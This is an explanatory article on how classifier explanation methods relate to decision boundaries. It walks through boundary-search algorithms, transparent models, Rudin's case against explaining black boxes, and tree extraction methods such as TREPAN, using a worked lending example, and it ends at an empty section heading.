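# Explanation methods for classifiers and their relation to decision boundaries

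## Classifiers, decision boundaries and how to find where a prediction changes

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or an email, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. People can write classifiers by hand, but most now come from machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a model until its labels largely match those of known examples. Some of these models are short enough to understand by reading them. Others, especially neural networks, combine thousands or millions of numbers, and a rejected loan applicant could read all of them without learning the reason for the decision. Explanation methods try to provide that reason. Many do so by working out how the input would have to differ for the label to differ. The decision boundary is where the label changes, so it is a natural starting point for comparing these methods.

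### Score, threshold and label

Most classifiers compute a score for the input, often an estimated probability, and then compare it with a threshold to choose a label. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, treats these steps as separate problems, like estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is 0.5 for probabilities and 0 for other scores, though scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* notes that this may not be the best choice for a given task. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it gains on a good one might approve only applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.8. Raising the threshold changes some labels without affecting the scores.

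An input with d numerical features is a point in d-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes. With two classes, these are the points where the score equals the threshold. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, call them flip points. With more classes, the model computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score, so the boundary between classes i and j is where their scores are equal and no other class has a higher score. The whole boundary is the union of these pieces over all pairs of classes.

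Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write that a classifying network "can be described entirely in terms of its category decision boundaries", which is true of its labels but not its scores. The scores form a surface over the input space, and the boundary is a single contour line on that surface. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label, and the boundary alone does not show which of the two an input received.

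### A lender with two requirements

Suppose a lender considers only an applicant's income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It approves anyone whose income is at least 4 and whose savings are at least 3, and refuses everyone else. On a plot with income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis, the approved applicants fill a rectangle whose lower left corner is at (4, 3). The decision boundary is L-shaped, with one arm running up from that corner along income 4 and the other running right along savings 3.

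Applicant A has an income of 9 and savings of 3.5, and the lender approves. A's income could fall by 5 without changing the decision, but if A's savings fell by slightly more than 0.5, the lender would refuse. A is therefore 0.5 from the boundary, and the shortest path to it changes only savings. For an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1, the nearest boundary point is the corner, about 3.6 away, and reaching it requires raising both income and savings.

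Now suppose the lender's software computes a score before it answers. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−km)), where m is the smaller of the applicant's two surpluses (income minus 4, savings minus 3) and k is a constant. It lies between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5, which it reaches exactly when m is 0. For A, m is 0.5, so the score is 0.51 with k = 0.1 and 0.99 with k = 10. The two versions agree on the label of every possible applicant, and in both A is 0.5 from the boundary. A high score on its own is therefore poor evidence that an applicant is far from the boundary.

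The same gap between surface and boundary exists in neural networks. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) shows that searching where a network is most sensitive to small changes in its input can fail to find its boundary. Sensitivity can be lowest at the boundary or have no distinctive value there, and models that share a boundary can differ in this respect.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the distance to the boundary as the length of the smallest change r that gives x + r a different label from x. Under the lender's rule, the point (9, 3) is on the boundary but is still approved. Savings of 2.99 lead to refusal, and so do savings of 2.999, so there is always a closer refused point and none is the nearest. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary object to the phrase "closest" input with a different label for this reason, and look for the closest point on the boundary instead. The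 distinction makes little practical difference, because any search stops at finite precision and the distance is 0.5 either way.

The choice of units matters much more. If the lender recorded savings from 0 to 100 and left income at 0 to 10, A would be at (9, 35), five units from refusal along either the savings or the income axis. The lender's decisions would be the same, but A would no longer have a single nearest boundary point. Measuring distance to a boundary requires deciding how much of one feature is equivalent to a given amount of another, and the classifier does not determine this.

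### Access to the model

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes between access to the whole model with its weights, access to its scores, and access to its labels alone. Someone who can submit inputs and see outputs, but not the internals, has black-box access. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) describes a bank that uses another firm's credit model and gets back only a yes or a no. The bank may have to pay for each query, in which case extra queries add to its expenses as well as to the running time.

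Much of the work on finding decision boundaries comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. This research has a different purpose from explanation, but the search is nearly the same, because both look for a small change that moves an input across the boundary.

### Bisection

Bisection needs label access and two inputs with different labels. With A's income fixed at 9, the lender refuses at savings of 0 and approves at 10, so the decision changes somewhere between. The first query is the midpoint, 5, where the lender approves, so the change lies between 0 and 5. The lender refuses at 2.5, which narrows the range to 2.5–5. It approves at the next midpoints, 3.75 and 3.125, and refuses at 2.8125. Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries it is 10/1,024 wide, which locates the threshold to within 0.01. Ten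 more would locate it to within about 0.00001.

Bisection finds a single threshold among n ordered positions using on the order of log n label queries, and no method does substantially better. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) builds its results on this fact.

Bisection searches only along the line between two endpoints. If the label changes three times on that line, bisection finds one change and misses the other two. The point it finds is also usually not the nearest point on the boundary. Bisecting between A and a refused applicant at (0, 0) ends at about (7.7, 3), which is 1.38 from A, nearly three times the distance to the nearest boundary point. Varying one feature at a time can also miss the nearest change. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary illustrate this with an invented bail decision about a 40-year-old with two prior arrests. The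 recommendation would flip at age 54, or with no prior arrests, but the smallest change that flips it combines an age of 45 with one prior arrest.

### Growing Spheres

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, assume that the direction of the nearest boundary is unknown, and so they search in all directions at once. Their algorithm, Growing Spheres, runs as follows:

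1. Draw n random points in a small ball around the input and query the label of each.
2. If any label differs from the input's, the ball was too large to start from. Halve its radius and draw again, until all the labels agree.
3. Move outward in thin spherical shells, drawing n points in each, until a shell contains a point with a different label.
4. Keep the closest such point. Then reset its features to their original values one at a time, smallest change first, for as long as the label stays different.

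The search around A uses a starting radius of 0.1 and shells 0.1 thick, with 100 points in each. It finds only approvals out to 0.5. The shell from 0.5 to 0.6 extends below the savings arm of the boundary, and about one in eight of its points is refused. If the closest refused point is (9.1, 2.98), resetting income to 9 keeps the refusal, but resetting savings would undo it. The result is therefore (9, 2.98), which correctly differs from A only in savings.

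The method needs only the classifier's labels and features on a common scale, without training data, scores or a second input to start from. But it uses many queries, about 600 in the run above. Laugel and colleagues used 10,000 points per shell and a radius step of 0.001 in their experiment on predicting the popularity of news articles. With those settings, the lender would have to answer about five million queries about A. Coarser shells require fewer queries but may overshoot the boundary.

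### Following the slope, with gradients or without

DeepFool uses the score surface to choose a direction. When the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at f(x) = 0, the nearest boundary point lies along the direction of w, at a distance of exactly |f(x)| divided by the length of w. For a network, DeepFool approximates the curved score surface with its tangent plane at the current point, moves to where the plane reaches zero, and repeats this until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2 percent to land across the boundary rather than on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest change, but in their tests on image networks it found changes about five times smaller than a well-known one-step method did.

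DeepFool needs gradients, the rates at which the score changes with each feature, and a lender that answers only yes or no doesn't provide them. Even with gradients, the result depends on the shape of the score surface. If DeepFool is applied to the lender's probability score minus 0.5, the step from A is 0.50 long when k = 0.1, which is right. When k = 10, the step is 7.42 long and lands at savings of about −3.9, because the surface is almost flat near 0.99 and the linear approximation reaches the threshold much too late. (Using the raw number km, before the formula turns it into a probability, fixes the problem in this case.) *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports a related problem in real networks. When networks were trained far beyond the point of best test performance, inputs away from the boundary increasingly had loss gradients close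 to zero, and many had gradients of exactly zero, which give a gradient-based search no direction to follow.

HopSkipJump, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, estimates the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary using only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts from any input whose label differs from the original's, for instance the original image plus enough noise, and bisects toward the original until it reaches the boundary. It then queries the classifier at many small random displacements from that point. To estimate the perpendicular direction, it adds up the displacements that keep the different label and subtracts those that lose it. It steps in that direction, into the region with the different label, and bisects toward the original again.

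Suppose the search starts from the boundary point (7.7, 3) that bisection found for A. With small displacements, the estimated direction is straight down, toward lower savings. A step of 1.38 downward and another bisection lead to about (8.7, 3), so the distance from A falls from 1.38 to 0.61 in one round. But a search that began at (0, 3.5) would first meet the boundary on the other arm, at (4, 3.5), where the direction back to A is perpendicular to the boundary. With small displacements, it would stay there and return a distance of 5. This is consistent with the convergence theorem that Chen and colleagues prove, which guarantees a point that no small adjustment improves, not the nearest point overall. The distance from an input to any other input with a different label is an upper limit on its distance to the boundary, but none of these searches gives a lower limit.

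### Why many dimensions make the search harder

In two dimensions, a random direction from A has a fair chance of leading roughly toward the savings arm, but in many dimensions almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the nearest boundary point. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that in d dimensions the distance to the boundary along a random direction is typically about √d times the distance to its nearest point, provided the boundary does not curve too sharply. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55.

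Sampling in spheres works badly in high dimensions. Consider a flat boundary and a sphere whose radius is 10 percent more than the distance to it. In two dimensions, about 14 percent of the sphere's points lie across the boundary. In 100 dimensions the share is less than one in 10^38, so no practical number of samples is likely to find one. Growing Spheres would keep increasing the radius until a sample landed across the boundary, much further out.

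HopSkipJump works better because it collects information about direction, but it also needs more queries for larger images. On small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. On ImageNet pictures, which have about 150,000 pixel values each, the search had not settled after 25,000 queries.

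For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues found the closest point on the decision boundary, then the closest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also used bisection to locate the boundary along random directions in between. After the first few directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly. The boundary is therefore close in dozens of independent directions. Fifty is still few out of 3,072 input dimensions, so blind sampling is unlikely to find these directions, but a search with gradients reasonably could.

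Finding where a prediction changes can be hard even with full access to the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study models with yes/no features and ask whether changing at most k of them can change the label. An efficient algorithm answers this for decision trees and linear models, but for neural networks the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm handles every case unless P = NP. The survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) finds that the problem is hard for most kinds of model. Decision trees are among the exceptions, as are monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature only ever pushes the label one way. The lender's rule is both a decision tree and monotonic, which is why its boundary is easy to discuss.

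Mapping an entire boundary is a separate task. Black and colleagues count the label queries needed to recover every label in a pool of n points with d features. If a small decision tree produced the labels and each leaf has its own label, the learner needs on the order of d + log n queries. If the classes are a few boxes that may overlap, the number rises to about d log(n/d), because each face of a box can have a separate threshold to find. When several leaves share a label, as the lender's two routes to refusal do, for some trees the learner must query a constant fraction of the pool.

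### Three families of explanation

People can see how a transparent-by-design model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, reaches each label by reading the model itself. Model extraction fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to an opaque model's predictions over the whole input space and uses the surrogate as the explanation. Perturbation methods, the best known being LIME, alter a single input many times and describe how the output changes.

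Fidelity, one standard for judging the results, is the measured agreement between a surrogate and the classifier over a stated set of inputs. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018), for instance, measures it inside a sphere around the input. Fidelity can depend heavily on the set chosen. The surrogate "approve if savings are at least 3" matches the lender's decision for every applicant whose income is 4 or more, but on only 72 percent of the full square.

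Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly represents what the prediction depends on. Whether high fidelity near the input ensures faithfulness depends on which inputs are used to measure fidelity, although Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) write in *ABLE* as though it were always enough. Suppose the lender's past applicants who own a car are exactly those with savings of at least 3. A surrogate that checks income and car ownership then matches every past decision, so its fidelity on those applicants is perfect, but the lender never considered car ownership.

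Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, or the random sample used to produce the explanation, changes slightly. It is desirable, but a method can be stable without being correct. For example, a method that outputs "income" for every applicant is perfectly stable but wrong about A.

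## Models that are transparent by design

Probing a classifier from outside, as the searches described so far do, is often unnecessary when the model is transparent by design. Anyone who has the model can work out its decision boundary from its form, though how easy this is depends on the kind of model and its size.

### Linear models and scoring systems

A linear model multiplies each feature in x by a weight in w, adds the products and a constant b, and compares the total with zero. Its boundary, where w·x + b = 0, is a straight line for two features, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. DeepFool's formula for the distance to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, is exact for every input to a linear model.

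Suppose a second lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 12. Applicant A, with an income of 9 and savings of 3.5, has a total of 16. A could lose up to 4 of income or 2 of savings and still be approved, and the nearest boundary point is 4/√5 (about 1.8) away. No choice of weights reproduces the first lender's L-shaped boundary, because in a linear model a high enough income can make up for low savings.

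Scoring systems are linear models with small whole-number weights, which people can add up by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and has two other terms. A total of 1 means a risk of 50 percent, and a total of 2 means 73.1 percent. A person released at 24 with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance, has 2 points, and the same person released at 25 has 1. On a plot of age against arrests, the boundary is a series of steps because each term has its own threshold.

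### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. The first lender's rule is a tree with two splits:

1. If savings are below 3, refuse. Otherwise go to the second test.
2. If income is below 4, refuse. Otherwise approve.

Each endpoint of the tree, or leaf, covers a box with sides parallel to the axes. The decision boundary consists of the edges where boxes with different labels meet, so a threshold in the tree is not always part of it. If an applicant with an income of 1 raises their savings from 2.9 to 3.1, they move to a different leaf, but the lender refuses them either way.

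A rule list is a tree with one long branch, in which the first rule that fits an input determines its label. Rudin gives an example produced from Florida court data by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The prediction would change for a 23-year-old with two prior offences on turning 24, and for a 30-year-old with three after one more offence.

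### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) defines the classifier version as a constant plus one curve per feature, with the label depending on whether the sum is at least zero. The boundary is where the sum equals zero. To find it, a reader takes a value from each curve and adds them to the constant.

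Suppose a third lender gives one point per unit of income, up to 6 points, and two points per unit of savings, also up to 6, and approves applicants who score at least 8. An applicant with an income of 6 or more needs savings of 1. An applicant with an income of 4 needs savings of 2, and one with an income of 2 needs savings of 3. Below an income of 2, no amount of savings is enough. The points curves for income and savings are both easy to read, but the savings an applicant needs depend on their income.

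Additive models can also have decision boundaries with sharp corners. A model that gives one point for an income of at least 4 and one for savings of at least 3, and requires two points to pass, reproduces the first lender's rule exactly. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, builds its curves from many small trees, so they have steps like these. It can also include surfaces for pairs of features, which capture effects that separate curves cannot.

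### How training places the boundary

Training finds the boundary using labelled examples. To choose a split, a typical tree learner sorts the examples by each feature in turn and tries a threshold in every gap between neighbouring values. It keeps the threshold that best separates the labels. The useful thresholds lie between examples with different labels, so the learner is in effect searching for places where the label changes.

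The examples do not determine where in the gap the threshold should go. Suppose that, among past applicants with sufficient income, the highest savings of anyone refused were 2.6 and the lowest of anyone approved were 3.2. Every threshold in between fits these records equally well. A common choice is the midpoint, 2.9, but the resulting tree approves someone with savings of 2.95, whom the lender would refuse. The tree shows its own threshold exactly, but that threshold may differ from the lender's.

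The training method also determines how long the model is. CART, a tree algorithm from 1984, chooses one split at a time and then prunes. CORELS instead minimises the share of misclassified examples plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin writes that step-by-step methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. Finding the best short model is computationally hard in general, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

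### Where readability runs out

A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves has only 12 tests on each path, so a person can easily check why it gave one applicant a particular label. Finding the nearest applicant with a different label requires measuring the distance to every leaf with that label, which is quick for a computer but impractical by hand. A tree's size also limits what explanation methods can convey. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that some methods reveal something about shallow trees but nothing about trees of unlimited depth.

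Rudin points out that a large model's decisions can still have short explanations. If a lender has hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, it need only show an applicant one that applies. But removing that ground may not change the decision. One of Rudin's example models refuses anyone with at least four bad past trades (credit accounts that went wrong), and also anyone with a short credit history and at least one bad trade. If an applicant with a short history and four bad trades had only three, the model would still refuse them under the second rule.

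When a linear model has hundreds of correlated features, the distance formula still works, but the data may not determine the weights. Suppose two features, u and v, are equal for every past applicant. The scores 2u − 8, u + v − 8 and 10u − 8v − 8 are then identical on all the records, yet the last one appears to penalise v. For an applicant with u = v = 6, the distances to the three boundaries are 2, 2.8 and 0.3. The weights are easy to read but are a poor guide to which features matter, and the nearest boundary point may describe an applicant who could not exist.

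One can find the fewest features whose change could flip an additive model's label by calculating how far each curve could move the total toward the threshold, then taking the largest movements first. Finding each curve's highest or lowest value can be hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, the problem is NP-complete when the curves are neural networks or boosted trees, but efficiently solvable when they are splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomials). If each feature has a short list of possible values, the problem is efficiently solvable for all of these curves. These are worst-case results. If the software stores each curve as a table, as it often does for EBMs, searching the table is enough to find the highest or lowest value.

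### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models, and that explaining opaque ones is a poor substitute. The argument has five premises:

1. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. It cannot match the original everywhere, or it could replace it.
2. The explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs, and its recipient cannot tell which. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time.
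3. Even where the two models agree, they may use different features.
4. A transparent model is its own explanation, so it avoids these problems.
5. With structured data and meaningful features, transparent models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.

Rudin illustrates the third premise with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin also objects on practical grounds that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1 percent of them, most forms contain at least one error.

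The first premise is too strong if it covers every kind of explanation. The statement "With an income of 9, the lender refuses anyone whose savings are below 3" is short and exactly true, but it could not replace the lender's rule. Rudin separately discusses statements about what would change a decision, and objects that the smallest change may not be the easiest for the applicant. That is a fair objection to their usefulness, but it does not make them false. The fourth premise is true of what the model computes, though a tree with 4,096 leaves does little to help someone understand the whole policy.

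Rudin derives from these premises a possible rule that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate transparent one exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of transparent alternatives. Both proposals would mean testing the fifth premise case by case.

### The Rashomon set

The main objection to transparent models is that they may predict less accurately. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan gains little from being able to read the rule. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped develop CART, called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

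Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers with another of Breiman's ideas. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. When outcomes are noisy, as loan repayments are, many different models are about equally accurate, so the set is large. Simple functions can often closely approximate complicated ones, so a large set is likely to include some simple models. Rudin adds that Breiman underrated trees because he judged them all by CART, which does not search for the most accurate tree of a given size.

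This makes an accurate simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Someone still has to find it, though that is becoming easier. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) recovers almost the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods.

When the Rashomon set is large, the boundary also depends partly on which model is chosen. All the trees with a savings threshold between 2.6 and 3.2 belong to the same set, but they disagree about an applicant with savings of 2.95. The differences can be larger. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models with similar accuracy that use different numbers of features and differently shaped curves. Rudin considers this an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. It is less reassuring for a refused applicant, whom another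 equally accurate model might have approved.

### How large the accuracy gap is now

The TabArena benchmark (*TabArena*, 2025) compares methods on tables of data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports its results for 99 methods, four of which are below, on 38 classification datasets. The two measures, Elo and improvability, are explained in *TabPFN-3* (2026). A method that leads another by 400 Elo points should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. A method's improvability is how much lower the best method's error is than its own on each dataset, on average.

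| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, a pretrained neural network | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees (tuned) | 1,340 | 20.5% |
| EBM (tuned) | 1,268 | 22.7% |
| Linear model (tuned) | 1,027 | 33.1% |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM about 60 percent of the time, which is a modest disadvantage for the transparent model. LimiX-2 should beat the EBM about 98 percent of the time. Networks pretrained on large numbers of other tables now clearly outperform both the EBM and ordinary boosted trees. Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems is therefore out of date as a general description of tabular data.

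The gap can still nearly vanish on a particular problem. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten classifiers trained to identify past heart attacks among 442,067 survey respondents. The EBM reached an AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, of 0.8430. Logistic regression, a linear model, reached 0.8405, and the best model, a pretrained network, reached 0.8440. Removing two features that reveal an existing heart diagnosis lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between models. Under Rudin's argument, models should differ little on noisy problems like this one.

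The explainable boosting machine (EBM) detected 89.0 percent of men's heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of women's, and its terms showed how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nearly closed the gap by editing those terms and adjusting the constant for each sex. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and also worked for XGBoost.

More flexible additive models are more accurate but can be harder to read. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that ranks in the top third on another large benchmark. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the pairwise surfaces in models such as EBMs are often too irregular to interpret, and finds that much simpler surfaces come close in accuracy on six datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking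 among seven transparent methods on 79 classification datasets, so no single one is a safe default.

Image classifiers described as transparent are usually neural networks in which only the last step is transparent. Prototype models compare parts of an image with learned examples and add up the similarities. One such model, *OPAL* (2026), matched or beat its opaque counterpart in 39 of 45 tests, with an average gain of 2.94 percentage points. But Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *MonoQPM* (2026) that people usually cannot predict what such a network will treat as similar. Their earlier model describes each class with at most five features, yet a single feature can respond to both birds and cars.

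Concept bottleneck models score named concepts, such as "striped wing", and use the scores to choose a label. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models are substantially less accurate than opaque ones once researchers control for leakage, in which concept scores carry extra information about the label. It also cites a finding that replacing the concepts with random words can give similar accuracy. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), training on strict yes-or-no concepts reduces leakage but also significantly reduces accuracy. If the last step is linear, the boundary between two labels is a hyperplane in the space of concept scores. The distance formula then gives how far the scores must move to reach the boundary, but even without leakage it doesn't identify which pixels would move them.

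There is less evidence for text. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) reports only a handful of concept bottleneck models for language tasks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 built-in concepts. A person can inspect any one of these concepts, but there are so many that working out what would change a prediction again requires a computer.

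## Extracting a simple model that copies the whole classifier

An organisation that already relies on an opaque classifier can fit a surrogate, usually a decision tree, to that classifier over the whole input space. The classifier labels any input it is given, so the training data need not be real cases with known outcomes. The learning algorithm can generate as many examples as the query limit allows and choose them where they are most useful.

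### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. Many earlier methods required a particular network architecture or training procedure, or produced rule sets too long to understand. TREPAN only submits inputs to the network and records the labels it returns, so it also works for other kinds of classifier.

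An ordinary tree learner divides a fixed set of examples at every split, so it has very few left when it chooses the splits near the bottom. TREPAN generates new inputs at each node that pass all the tests above it and so would reach that node. It draws the value of each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, then uses the network to label the inputs. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split.

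TREPAN next splits the leaf with the highest priority, which is the share of inputs that reach the leaf multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose a tree that copies the first lender has only separated incomes below 4 from the rest, and the invented applicants cover the square evenly. The low-income leaf always agrees with the lender, so its priority is 0. The other leaf receives 60 percent of applicants, and its label, "approve", disagrees with the lender for 30 percent of them. Its priority is therefore 0.18, and TREPAN splits it next. A leaf becomes final when TREPAN estimates, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of the inputs reaching it have the same label. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit.

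Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard learner that builds trees directly from the training data. In the table, accuracy is agreement with the true labels and fidelity is agreement with the network, both on test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
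| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits with 36 conditions in total (a split can require, say, at least two of three conditions), while C4.5's averaged 155 splits. A short tree with good accuracy therefore existed for this task, but C4.5 did not find it. Both methods choose one split at a time, but TREPAN can query the network to get far more data for each choice.

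### Sampling inside a leaf

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, developed a similar algorithm and proved that it converges. It runs as follows:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the training inputs.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and gives every input the most common label.
3. For each leaf, draw n inputs from the part of the distribution that reaches it, and query the classifier for their labels.
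4. For each feature and threshold, calculate how much a split there would reduce the mixing of labels. This reduction is the gain.
5. Make the split with the largest gain anywhere in the tree, and give each new leaf its most common label.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the tree reaches its size limit or the largest gain is zero.

Bastani and colleagues measure mixing by Gini impurity. If p_y is the share of a leaf's inputs with label y, and P is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf, its weighted impurity is

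H = (1 − Σ p_y²) · P.

The gain is the impurity of the leaf minus the impurities of the two leaves that would replace it.

Suppose again that applicants cover the first lender's square evenly. The lender approves 42 percent of them, so the impurity of the whole square is 1 − 0.42² − 0.58², or 0.487. A split at savings 3 has a gain of 0.151 and a split at income 4 has a gain of 0.235, so the algorithm splits on income. It then splits the higher incomes at savings 3, with a gain of 0.252. Every leaf now contains a single label, so no further split has any gain and the algorithm stops. The tree has the same decision boundary as the lender's rule, although it tests income first and the rule, as written earlier, tests savings first.

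Splitting a leaf gains nothing if all its inputs have the same label, because its impurity is already zero. The algorithm therefore splits only leaves that the boundary crosses. But splitting some of these leaves also gains nothing. Suppose a classifier approves applicants when exactly one of income and savings is above 5. Any single split leaves half the applicants on each side approved, so with unlimited samples the algorithm would stop at one leaf and be wrong half the time. With a finite sample, chance differences usually give some split a small positive gain. The algorithm then makes a fairly arbitrary first split, after which it can find useful ones.

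The convergence theorem has the same limitation. As the number of samples n grows, the extracted tree approaches the one this step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited samples. More samples reduce the random error in choosing splits, but the limiting tree can still disagree with the classifier because it is too small or the procedure stopped too early.

Querying the classifier on new inputs matters most for splits deep in the tree, where few training examples remain. In their main test, Bastani and colleagues had 404 training patients with 384 features each. In a balanced tree with 31 nodes, each of the lowest splits would have to be chosen from those features using only about 50 patients. An earlier method, "born-again" trees, also generates new inputs, but it draws them from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf,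 collecting 1,000 examples there takes about a million draws.

Bastani and colleagues avoid this waste by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions in which the features are independent within each component. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, so the algorithm can choose a component in proportion to how much of it lies in the box, then draw each feature separately from a bell curve cut off at the box's sides, which ensures that every draw reaches the leaf. However, assuming independence within components loses some of the relationships between features.

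### Early tests of extracted trees

The two main models in the 2017 tests were a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained to identify patients at high risk of diabetes, and a controller for cart-pole, a simulated cart that must move left or right to balance a pole. For both models, the extracted trees had higher fidelity at every tree size tested than either born-again trees or CART trees trained on the original inputs with the classifier's labels.

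They also had higher fidelity than CART in all 12 comparisons on other models and datasets, but often only slightly. Fidelity here is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For a forest that classified skin diseases, they scored 0.970 and CART scored 0.967. For a forest trained on prostate cancer data, they scored 0.900 and CART scored 0.818.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and counted how often two of them had the same feature and threshold at the same node. With n = 20,000, the average agreement was 0.67 for their algorithm and 0.25 for born-again trees. With n = 2,000, it was 0.52 and 0.22. Even with 20,000 samples per estimate, about a third of the nodes differed between runs of their algorithm on the same classifier, so readers should be careful about attaching meaning to any one threshold.

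In a test of whether people could use the trees, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a 31-node tree and a shorter rule list, both extracted from the diabetes forest. The students were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02). On a question about which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91 percent answered correctly with the tree and 65 percent with the list. On cart-pole, the difference between a tree and a set of rules was not significant. The participants were unusually well prepared, so the study is weak evidence of how patients or doctors would do.

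The diabetes tree also predicted low risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they had any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself had this pattern. Using the forest's predictions to allocate preventive care could therefore take help away from patients whose doctor visits had kept their risk low.

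### Choosing queries

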